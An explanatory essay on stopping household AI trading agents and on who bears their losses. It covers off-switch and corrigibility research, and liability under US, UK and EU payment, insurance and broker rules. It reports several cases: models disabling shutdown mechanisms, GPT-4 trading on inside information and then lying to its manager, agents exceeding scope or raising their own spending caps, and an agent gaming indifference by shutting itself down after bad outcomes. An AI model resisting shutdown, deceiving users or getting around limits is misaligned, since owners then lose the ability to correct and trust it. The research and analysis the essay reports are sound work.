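Suppose the agent's only goal is to bring its $10,000 account to $12,000 by December, and the account stands at $11,500 when the household decides to stop it. If the agent ranks its options only by their chance of reaching $12,000, it will rank being stopped below almost any option that lets it keep trading. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes its co-author Stuart Russell making the same point about a simpler task, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

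Nobody programmed the agent in this example to protect itself. It has a reason to stay on only because it can't finish the task otherwise. This contradicts some researchers' reply that a machine has no reason to resist unless somebody programs it to protect itself.

The argument applies most clearly to an agent that maximises a single score. Language models don't necessarily work that way, but some have behaved as the argument suggests. In 2025, the safety group Palisade Research reported that several leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when they were instructed not to interfere with it. The models may have valued staying on, or they may just have given too much weight to finishing the task.

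### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions in which a machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch. In their game, a machine is considering an action whose value to its owner is U. The owner knows U, but the machine can only estimate how likely each value is. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the owner to allow it or switch the machine off. Switching off is worth 0.

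The machine's goal is to do what is best for the owner, so acting at once is worth E[U], the average value of the action over all the possibilities. A rational owner will allow the action only if it is beneficial, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], the average with every loss replaced by zero. Waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is better if the machine thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

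Suppose the household's agent is considering selling the older shares. If the household needs a new roof, the sale is worth $1,000 because it avoids the interest on a loan. If instead one of the adults is about to stop working, the sale costs the household $1,500, because waiting until next year would lower its tax rate on the $15,000 gain from 15 to 5 per cent. The agent puts the chance of the first case at 0.7 and of the second at 0.3.

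- Acting alone is worth 0.7 × $1,000 − 0.3 × $1,500 = $250.
- Deferring to the owner is worth 0.7 × $1,000 + 0.3 × $0 = $700.

The $450 difference is the expected loss that the owner prevents. An agent that cares only about the household's interests would therefore ask the owner and leave the off switch working.

This result depends on the owner knowing something the agent doesn't. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this explicit by modeling the action's value as random and known only to the human. The household knows whether it needs a roof but not whether the shares will rise next week, so asking would gain nothing if the share price were the agent's only uncertainty. The game also assumes that asking has no downside. A $450 benefit easily justifies a phone notification, but a benefit of a few cents on a grocery order might not.

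### An owner who makes mistakes

Owners sometimes refuse good proposals and approve bad ones. If an owner makes each kind of mistake at the same rate *e*, deferring is worth 700(1 − *e*) − 450*e*, or 700 − 1,150*e* dollars. This is more than the $250 from acting alone when *e* is below 450/1,150, or about 0.39. If the owner decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth only $125.

But the two kinds of mistake rarely occur at the same rate. The table applies the approval rates from Hossain and colleagues' file-sharing experiment to the share sale, so the amounts are only illustrative.

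| Owner | Approves a good sale | Approves a bad sale | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 0% | $700 |
| Sees the clearest screen in the experiment | 85.8% | 24.2% | $492 |
| Sees only a short description | 91.7% | 55.0% | $394 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | $250 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | $125 |

Deferring to an owner who approves every sale works out no worse than letting the agent act alone, apart from the time the owner spends tapping "yes". Deferring becomes worse only when the owner loses more by refusing good sales than they save by stopping bad ones.

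Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a more generous assumption, that people seldom make mistakes when a lot is at stake. The chance that the owner allows an action is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable owner. If β is $1,000, the owner allows the good sale 73 per cent of the time and the bad one 18 per cent, and deferring is worth about $430.

"The Off-Switch Game" also gives a general formula for a machine whose beliefs about U, the action's value to the owner, follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C), where π′ is how quickly the owner's chance of approving rises with the action's value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the owner overrules the machine's best guess. The advantage is larger when the machine is unsure and the owner can tell good actions from bad ones, and smaller when the machine expects a big gain or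 loss and the owner often overrules it.

A confident agent will therefore tolerate fewer mistakes from its owner. If the household's agent becomes 99 per cent sure that the sale is good, acting alone is worth $975, while deferring to an owner who never makes mistakes is worth $990. If the owner is wrong more than about 1.5 per cent of the time, acting alone is worth more. An agent could become this confident just by finding a roofer's quote in the household's email. In the model used by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine can learn about the owner's wishes only from the owner's decision. They acknowledge that a real machine with other sources might disable the switch, gather information and then decide for itself.

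An agent that is too uncertain about its owner's wishes can't choose useful actions to propose, so making it doubt everything is not a solution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent was most useful to its owner when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

Sometimes a machine should not defer at all. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. The same reasoning is dangerous in a brokerage account, because an agent that estimated its owner's error rate at 40 per cent would conclude that it should ignore the owner. An adult's right to stop an agent from spending their money shouldn't depend on the agent's estimate of their judgement. The broker should therefore enforce the stop regardless of what the agent calculates.

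### When the agent's goal is wrong

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes three approaches to shutdown: making the agent uncertain about its owner's wishes, making it indifferent to being stopped, and making it behave as if it will never be stopped.

Soares and colleagues had already objected to the first approach because an agent may be uncertain about some of its owner's wishes but certain of a mistaken rule for learning them. They describe a system that tries to maximise people's internal satisfaction and might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anybody who tried to stop it from drugging people. A financial agent might likewise be unsure which shares the household prefers but certain that more money is better. If the household stopped the agent because they wanted a quieter life, it could treat the stop as evidence that they disliked the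 shares.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when the mistake is a simple programming error. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the theory behind the off-switch game.) A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which value is correct. The machine's program has a 10 per cent chance of containing a wrong sign, which makes it value the −50 outcome at +54. A faulty machine always takes the risky action, whatever the human recommends. Even if the human gives the best possible advice, the average result across working and faulty machines is −1.05 points for the human.

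A shutdown button doesn't help if the faulty machine can decide whether to obey it. If the programmers instead make the machine shut down on command, whatever its goals, the human can average 0.9 points by always recommending the safe action and ordering a shutdown if the machine doesn't take it.

The same error would reverse the result in the household's example. Suppose the agent counts the $1,500 of extra tax as a gain. It then calculates that acting alone is worth 0.7 × $1,000 + 0.3 × $1,500, or $1,150, while deferring is worth only $700, because the household would refuse the sale that the agent values at $1,500. The agent therefore acts alone, and it wrongly interprets any refusal as the household's mistake.

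Supporters of the uncertainty approach can reply that the agent should also doubt its own goals and calculations. Carey accepts that the approach works if the agent's uncertainty covers everything that matters, but argues that nobody could program this without approximations and errors. A shutdown button is most useful when the programmers have made a mistake they don't know about.

Another proposal is to have the machine follow human orders for a trial period and act independently only if it has predicted those orders accurately. Carey shows that this can also fail if the machine's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same, because the machine will appear to predict the human perfectly during the trial and then repeatedly choose the bad action.

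Making an agent indifferent to being stopped has different problems. Soares and colleagues examine an agent that, when stopped, receives a reward equal to what it would have expected from continuing. If the reward is too low, the agent has a reason to prevent the stop, and if it is too high, the agent has a reason to cause one, perhaps by behaving badly enough to alarm its owner.

Even exact compensation can lead to strange behaviour. In one example, a coin toss is worth 10 points to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 points on average. But the agent can build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent then keeps running only after heads, so this plan scores 10 points under the formula. A trading agent with the same flaw might provoke its owner into stopping it whenever a trade went badly.

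An indifferent agent also has no reason to make sure its helpers can be stopped. Soares and colleagues prove that it would accept any loss of its ability to shut down for the slightest gain on its task. The household's agent would use a helper that ignored stop commands if doing so saved a cent. Revoking an agent's access should therefore also revoke the access of every helper it has appointed.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward score can satisfy all the requirements that Soares and colleagues set for shutdown in every environment of a certain type, including one where the agent can tamper with its own reward. It proposes keeping several scores and ranking them, so that the agent considers its task only after satisfying the safety goals. No trading profit could then outweigh obeying a stop command. This avoids the delicate balancing that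 indifference requires, but developers would still have to get the safety goals right.

Carey's remedy is easier to apply at home. He recommends a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. A broker's disconnect button similarly operates outside the agent. Carey also shows that a forced shutdown fails if the machine can avoid the situation where it must obey. A household agent might do this through a second login, a helper with its own access, or an automation stored elsewhere.

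Soares and colleagues would not be satisfied with this remedy alone. They think it is unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but can't, because a smarter-than-human agent might find a way around a limit that seems solid. That is good advice for developers, but a household can only limit what the agent can reach. Doing so leaves the agent fewer ways to get around a stop.

### A trading agent that hid its reasons

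An agent can also weaken its owner's control by hiding what it has done, since an owner who doesn't know about a problem has no reason to stop the agent. In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would hide its actions in a simulated investment firm.

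GPT-4 managed a firm's trades and reported to a manager. To put it under pressure, the researchers sent it a message that the firm was doing badly, made a search for good trades fail, and gave it a gloomy forecast. It then received a tip about an unannounced merger, along with a reminder that management disapproved of insider trading. Nobody told it to use the tip or to lie.

GPT-4 traded on the tip in about three-quarters of the runs. In about nine out of ten of those, it gave the manager a false explanation for the trade, such as market trends, so roughly two runs in three included both a forbidden trade and a false explanation. When the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger, it usually said no. The model made fewer forbidden trades when the researchers reduced the pressure or explicitly told it not to trade on inside information.

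The experiment showed that a model could deceive its user without being told to, but the researchers had designed the scenario to tempt it. The rates therefore don't measure how often GPT-4 would have deceived an ordinary investor. They are even weaker evidence about current models, which have had several more years of training and testing. The most relevant recent evidence comes from other kinds of work.

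### Agents that exceed their authority

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope or on telling users about its work.

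The model had become less likely to leave tasks unfinished, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Owners would otherwise welcome that improvement, but the problem came with it. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permissions while still letting it push through obstacles. A household faces the same trade-off when it wants its agent to try another shop if the first has no filters, but not to try another account if the first has no money.

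The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found related behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model that OpenAI did release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs in simulated cybersecurity tests. The rate was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 took a smaller set of tests. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra continued even though its instructions prohibited any target not on a list. Its reasoning sometimes included an acknowledgement that an action was out of scope, followed by a justification that the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

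These rates don't carry over to household agents. AISI ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. Cybersecurity work also involves looking for ways past barriers, unlike paying an electricity bill. A household agent with only ten trading tools couldn't carry out most of the actions in those tests. GPT-6.1 Astra also never reached customers.

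But agents have also exceeded their authority outside simulations. OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Digital Trends reports that they broke in while trying to complete their assignment. In a household, the comparable barrier is a declined payment, so the tests in which nine of ten models raised their own spending caps are closer to home finance than any hacking exercise. Those tests suggest that an agent may treat a limit as an obstacle to get around, even when its task is only to buy something.

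AISI's findings also show why a household shouldn't rely on a list of forbidden actions. A home has many actions that nobody has explicitly forbidden, and a model that treats this as an excuse could take any of them. It is safer for the broker or device to accept only actions on a list of permitted ones. GPT-6 Astra ignored a list of this kind when it was only a soft limit.

Doubts about GPT-6.1 Astra's honesty matter most after a stop, when the household needs to know what the agent has left behind. The household should check the broker's order history, the card statement and the home platform's list of automations before reconnecting the agent.

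## Who bears the loss when an agent gets it wrong?

Stopping an agent doesn't bring back what it has already lost. In the United States, a household usually bears the loss from a bad trade itself, but it may have a claim against its bank for a payment to a fraudster, or against an insurer or manufacturer for damage from a burst pipe.

Suppose the hypothetical household suffers all three. Its agent misreads "avoid losses over 5 per cent" and sells the older shares for $38,000 just before they recover, leaving the household $1,700 worse off after tax. The agent then pays a forged $450 plumbing bill. In January, while the family is abroad, it turns off the heating, and a frozen pipe bursts and causes $12,000 of damage.

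### The unwanted share sale

US federal law has recognised contracts that software makes on a person's behalf since 2000, so the household can't undo the sale just because software made it. Exchanges can cancel trades made far from the market price, but this sale went through at a normal price.

The broker's terms also put the loss on the household. Robinhood tells customers in its help pages that when they use an agent to place orders, "all investment decisions are yours". In the small print on its product page, it adds that customers assume all risk for the agent's orders and that the company is not responsible for losses from the agent's decisions.

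The Securities Exchange Act voids any contract term in which a customer waives a broker's obligations under the Act. A household might therefore have a claim if the broker's controls failed, for example if the approval setting was on and the broker's software submitted an order without requesting approval. The agreement for Robinhood's employee testers made them responsible for trades even while the approval setting wasn't working. That may be acceptable for volunteers who test unfinished software, but it would be hard to defend in a contract with customers, who can't inspect or repair the setting.

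Robinhood's customer agreement requires arbitration, according to ConductAtlas' *Robinhood Customer Agreement*, so the household would probably have to take its claim there. For claims of up to $50,000, FINRA normally appoints one arbitrator, who decides from the documents unless the customer asks for a hearing. The household would have to show that the broker did something wrong. Showing that the agent misread an instruction probably wouldn't be enough, because the broker carried out the order it received.

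US investor insurance doesn't cover this loss either. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) restores missing shares and cash when a brokerage firm fails, up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 for cash. Here the broker is solvent and nothing is missing, because the account holds $38,000 in cash instead of the shares. If the broker failed the next day, SIPC would protect the $38,000 but would not pay for the recovery the household missed. SIPC doesn't protect cryptocurrency held through Robinhood.

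The household could also seek compensation from the company that supplied the model, but it would probably recover little. OpenAI's consumer terms have capped its liability at $100 or the customer's last 12 months of payments, whichever is greater. For a $20-a-month subscription, that is $240.

### The payment to a fraudster

Regulation E, which implements a 1978 law on electronic payments, limits what American consumers lose when somebody takes money from their bank account without permission. If a thief stole the agent's login and paid himself $450, the household would lose at most $50, provided it told the bank within two business days of learning of the theft. After that the limit rises to $500, and the household could lose more if it didn't report the theft within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that showed it. Neither the household's carelessness nor the bank's contract can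 raise these limits.

The forged bill is a harder case because the household's own agent sent the money. A transfer is unauthorised under Regulation E if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. Under the official commentary, a consumer who gives a card or login to another person, such as a relative or co-worker, is fully liable even if that person exceeds their authority. A bank could argue that the same rule applies to an agent, which would leave the household liable for the payment.

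The household could reply that Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. If the agent is only a tool, the question is who used it to initiate the payment. The regulation's commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if a criminal obtained the means of access by fraud, and the household could say that the fraudster took control of the agent similarly. The bank would answer that the fraudster never held the login and that the agent used access the household had willingly given it.

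Who bears the loss may depend on how the fraudster deceived the agent. Using hidden text to make the agent send money is fairly close to using a stolen card. Sending an ordinary-looking bill with a false account number is closer to tricking the owner into paying personally. Regulation E gives an owner who is tricked that way no refund, because the owner authorised the payment. If the agent pays an honest plumber twice, the household has to ask the plumber for the money back.

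The regulation predates AI agents and doesn't settle whether giving an agent access counts as authorisation. The household should still report the transfer at once. If the dispute reaches court, the bank must prove that the transfer was authorised.

When a household stops using an agent, it should tell the bank as well as disconnect the software. Under the co-worker rule, the consumer's liability for new transfers ends once the bank knows the other person no longer has permission. If the agent's access token still works after the disconnection, the agent might still make a payment, and a dated message to the bank would make that payment much easier to dispute.

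A different rule covers credit cards and limits the cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. But use counts as authorised if the person using the card had "apparent" authority, meaning that the cardholder made it look as though that person had permission. A household that has connected its agent to a card may find it hard to deny that the agent had apparent authority. The household can still dispute a charge for goods that never arrived.

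### The British and European rules

The three systems treat stolen access similarly but differ on payments that the customer was tricked into making.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's share of an unauthorised payment | $50 if reported promptly | Up to £35 | Up to €50 |
| Does gross negligence cost the customer the refund? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Refund if a fraudster tricks the customer into paying | No general right | Up to £85,000, less an excess of up to £100 | No general right yet |
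| Refund if a fraudster tricks the agent | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |

Since October 2024, British rules have required banks to refund customers who are tricked into making bank transfers within the country. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. A customer who personally paid a forged £450 bill could recover at least £350. But the rules define the fraud as one that deceives or manipulates the consumer, and in this case only the agent read the bill. Unless the bank accepted that a consumer can be deceived through an agent, the household could lose its protection by delegating the payment.

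In both Britain and the EU, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented in a form agreed with the bank. This gives banks some room to write terms under which an agent's instruction counts as consent. But banks generally have to verify online payments with two separate proofs of identity. If a bank skips that check on an unauthorised payment, the customer normally pays nothing unless they acted fraudulently. A bank that lets agents pay without the owner's fingerprint or code therefore takes on some of the risk.

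Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the recipient's name matches the account number before sending a transfer. A mismatch warning could expose the forged bill, but it may go to the agent, which could disregard it. A customer who continues after a warning generally bears the risk, so banks should send such warnings to the customer's phone.

In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation, which will apply only after a transition period. It would entitle customers to a refund if a fraudster deceived them by impersonating their bank, but not if the fraudster posed as a plumber.

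### The frozen pipe

The household would normally claim on its home insurance first. The standard American homeowner's policy, known as HO-3, excludes damage from frozen pipes unless the owner took reasonable care to keep the building heated or to shut off and drain the water. The insurer could argue that a family did not take reasonable care if it gave an agent full control of the heating in January without setting a minimum temperature. A minimum set in the thermostat would be good evidence of reasonable care, even if the thermostat then failed.

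Some British policies require owners to keep an empty house at a stated temperature in winter, such as 15°C. The 8°C floor in the earlier example would protect most pipes from freezing but not satisfy that condition. Many policies also stop covering water damage once a house has been empty for 30 or 60 days. The household should check its policy before it chooses a temperature floor.

If the insurer pays, the household bears only the deductible, say $1,000 of the $12,000, and the insurer can try to recover the rest from whichever company caused the damage.

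A new EU directive on product liability makes this kind of claim easier. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use and its effect on connected products. The directive also covers some digital services that a product needs to work, and its preamble mentions voice assistants that control other devices.

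If an agent sold for managing home heating turns the heating off in freezing weather to save $66, the household would have a strong argument that the agent is defective. The household's case against the thermostat's manufacturer would be weaker, since thermostats have always had an off switch. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the household can claim the full amount from any of them. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These powers would help a household that can't tell whether the model, the harness or the thermostat failed.

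The law is less clear if the household connected a general assistant to its thermostat through MCP. The assistant's maker didn't design it to control heating and may not have known about that thermostat, so each company can blame the other's product or the household's settings. The directive also allows a court to reduce compensation if the household was partly at fault. It exempts free, open-source software developed outside commercial activity, so a household that builds its own agent from such software may have nobody to claim against.

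Companies can't exclude this liability in their terms, unlike much of the risk in a brokerage contract. But the directive covers only injury, property damage and loss of data, not purely financial losses. If an agent misreads instructions, its maker could therefore be liable for a damaged pipe but not for a loss on a share sale. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make other claims over AI easier, but decided in 2025 to withdraw it.

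American product liability is mostly state law, and it too generally excludes purely financial losses. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot app to proceed, but the parties later settled. Britain still relies on its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which was written for physical goods and is unclear on whether it covers software. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, began reviewing the Act in 2025.

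### What FINRA expects of brokers

FINRA published its 2026 oversight report in December 2025, more than five months before Robinhood let customers connect agents. FINRA's summary warns of agents that act without approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, or take a series of steps that is hard to audit. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* adds that agents lack the tacit knowledge human employees have. A human trader would probably know that a family with a $15,000 gain doesn't want to sell everything over one bad week.

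*FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (Debevoise, 2025) recommends that firms keep logs of prompts and outputs, track which version of a model they used and when, and have people check regularly for errors. If a household disputes a loss, an arbitrator could use the logs to see whether the household wrote an ambiguous instruction or the agent ignored a clear one.

The measures in FINRA's 2026 oversight report are mostly suggestions. DLA Piper (2025) reads the report as expecting at least some human oversight or adapted testing, but notes that FINRA lists measures firms "may want to consider". Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) goes further and argues that a firm's duties to supervise and keep records change materially once its AI can act.

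All this advice concerns AI that brokers use in their own business. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reports that some firms were considering agents that devise trading strategies and execute orders. The advice is harder to apply to an outside agent that a customer connects, because the broker sees the orders but not the conversation that led to them.

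### The letter to the SEC

On 23 June 2026, Foster and Sherman, two Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions about agents that trade for retail investors (Foster and Sherman, 2026). The published letter has seven names on it, although Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026) gives the number as eight.

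The lawmakers accept that agents may help investors make faster and better-informed decisions. Their main complaint is that brokers' disclaimers leave responsibility unclear. They ask whether a customer's choice of an outside agent reduces any of the broker's duties, including the duties to supervise trading and to act in a customer's best interest when recommending an investment. They also ask when an AI developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser, and whether it would then owe the customer similar duties.

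The letter also asks whether the SEC has required or recommended funding limits, order-size limits, trade approval, transaction logs or dispute procedures. It asks whether the SEC has assessed prompt injection and herding, and whether Congress needs to pass new laws. *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Bill Foster, mentions the legal responsibilities of "AI agents themselves". Holding the agent responsible would not help the household, because an agent has no money of its own to pay compensation.

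The lawmakers asked for answers by 31 July. A personal blog, elmerdata.ai, had found no public reply by 13 August (*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, 2026), and none appears to have come out by December. The SEC may have answered privately, and a letter from members of Congress doesn't oblige it to reply. Hester Peirce, one of the two commissioners who received copies, left on 2 October, which reduced the five-member commission to two, according to the National Law Review's *Regulatory Update and Recent SEC Actions* (2026).

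The letter urges the SEC to return to the issues in its 2023 proposal, which would have required brokers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in their predictive software. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. A broker that earns money when customers trade has a conflict of interest if it also designs the agent that decides how often they trade.

### Whose tool is it?

Brokers have a reasonable case for treating an outside agent as the customer's own tool. The customer chooses it, pays for it and tells it what to do, while the broker can't see its reasoning or change its model. Brokers don't normally compensate customers who lose money by following a faulty spreadsheet. Roberts reports that Robinhood compares an agent's suggestions and actions to asking the internet or a friend, and does not regard hosting agents as financial advice. The comparison works better for suggestions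 than for actions, since a friend can't normally place the order. But even if the customer formally authorises a friend to trade, the broker isn't usually responsible for the friend's bad decisions.

The lawmakers reply that investors who trade through a registered broker reasonably expect certain protections, and that a label such as "third-party tool" shouldn't remove them. This argument is most persuasive for duties the broker can carry out without knowing how the agent works, such as keeping records, protecting accounts and enforcing the limits it advertises. It is much less persuasive as a reason to make the broker pay for every poor decision by software it didn't choose.

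The letter predates the agents inside Robinhood's app, and the description fits them less well. In its September announcement, Robinhood called them "a fully embedded AI experience". The employee agreement described the agent as "a first-party experience" powered by another company's model. Yet at the end of October, the small print on the page advertising these agents still described a product for connecting a "third-party AI agent", which Robinhood does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit". The company may have written those words for outside agents and kept them when it added its own.

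The table shows who controls each part, using the employee test as a guide to the in-app version.

| | Outside agent | Agent in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses which models are available | Customer | Robinhood |
| Has the contract with the model's supplier | Customer | Robinhood |
| Provides the trading tools | Robinhood | Robinhood |
| Provides the agent's built-in skills and interface | Mainly the AI company | Robinhood |
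| Keeps a log of prompts and outputs | AI company or customer | Robinhood |
| Sets the goal | Customer | Customer |

FINRA has long told brokers that they remain responsible for work they outsource. That principle could apply to Robinhood even though it didn't train the model and doesn't write the agent's answers. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about a fare. That decision doesn't bind American regulators, but a broker would struggle to explain why it should be responsible for its website and not for an agent in its app.

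Responsibility for a loss should probably depend on how the order was made as well as on the product. If the household types "Buy $200 of Ford stock", the in-app agent is carrying out the customer's decision. If the agent reads the household's portfolio and proposes a particular share, that looks much more like a recommendation, and US rules require a broker to consider the customer's best interest when making one. If the agent chooses and buys the share with approval turned off, it looks like a manager with discretion over the account. American brokers need written permission for such discretion, and a firm that manages accounts this way generally has to register as an investment adviser.

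Robinhood has a registered adviser for its managed portfolios. It also has an assistant, Cortex, that can prepare an order but can't execute it until the customer taps the final button, according to Robinhood's *Cortex Agreement*. Its agents resemble both, because they can choose and place trades like a portfolio manager, but under the terms, every decision counts as the customer's. The phrase "the customer's own tool" no longer accurately describes an in-app agent that trades without approval.

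### What each rule would lead firms to build

Suppose misread instructions cost one customer in 500 an average of $1,700 a year, or $3.40 when averaged over all customers. The broker could prevent half of these losses by asking the account owner to confirm any unusually large sale, at a cost of $1 per customer.

| Who bears the loss | Broker's saving from the check | Does it cover the $1 cost? |
|---|---|---|
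| Customer | $0 | No |
| Customer and broker equally | $0.85 | No |
| Broker | $1.70 | Yes |

The check is worth building because it prevents $1.70 of losses for $1. But if the customer bears the whole loss, the broker's only financial reason to build it is to attract or keep customers. Even if they split the loss equally, the check saves the broker only $0.85, which is less than it costs.

Making the broker refund every trading loss would be worse. The earlier bet had a 40 per cent chance of doubling $10,000 and a 60 per cent chance of losing it. With a guaranteed refund, that bet would on average gain the household $4,000 and cost the broker $6,000. Customers would tell their agents to gamble, and brokers would stop offering agents.

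If brokers were liable for everything outside agents do, they would probably block them. Some customers would then give an agent their own login and lose the protection of a separate account. Making AI developers liable would encourage them to train models that ask about ambiguous instructions and resist planted text. But developers might also make their models refuse trades altogether, and they can't enforce a cap inside a broker's systems.

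It would make more sense to assign each loss to whoever could have prevented it. The broker would pay if it let an order bypass an approval step or cap, or if its in-app agent disregarded a clear instruction. If an outside agent disregarded a clear instruction, its developer would pay. The household would bear the ordinary risk that a share it chose to buy falls in price. Ambiguous instructions such as "avoid losses over 5 per cent" would remain difficult, although it would be reasonable to expect a company that sells an agent for managing shares to make it ask which loss the owner means.

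Payments need a different rule, because a bank can refund a customer who paid a forged bill without encouraging customers to gamble. Britain splits the cost of refunding fraud victims equally between the sending and receiving banks, which gives the sending bank a reason to question unusual transfers and the receiving bank a reason to close fraudsters' accounts. Extending this rule to payments by deceived agents would give banks a reason to hold first payments to new recipients until the owner confirms them. It would also make banks more cautious about allowing agents at all.

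In the frozen-pipe case, strict liability encourages manufacturers to build a minimum temperature into the thermostat. A manufacturer could also protect itself by refusing commands from outside agents. That would be safe, but it would block useful commands, such as warming the house before energy prices rise.

Any rule that depends on who caused the loss requires evidence. The household should keep its original instructions and screenshots of its approval settings and spending limits, because the companies hold most of the other records. It should also complain through the broker's official channel. Robinhood warned its testers that the agent doesn't record complaints or pass them on, so typing "you sold my shares by mistake" into the chat doesn't file a complaint with the company.
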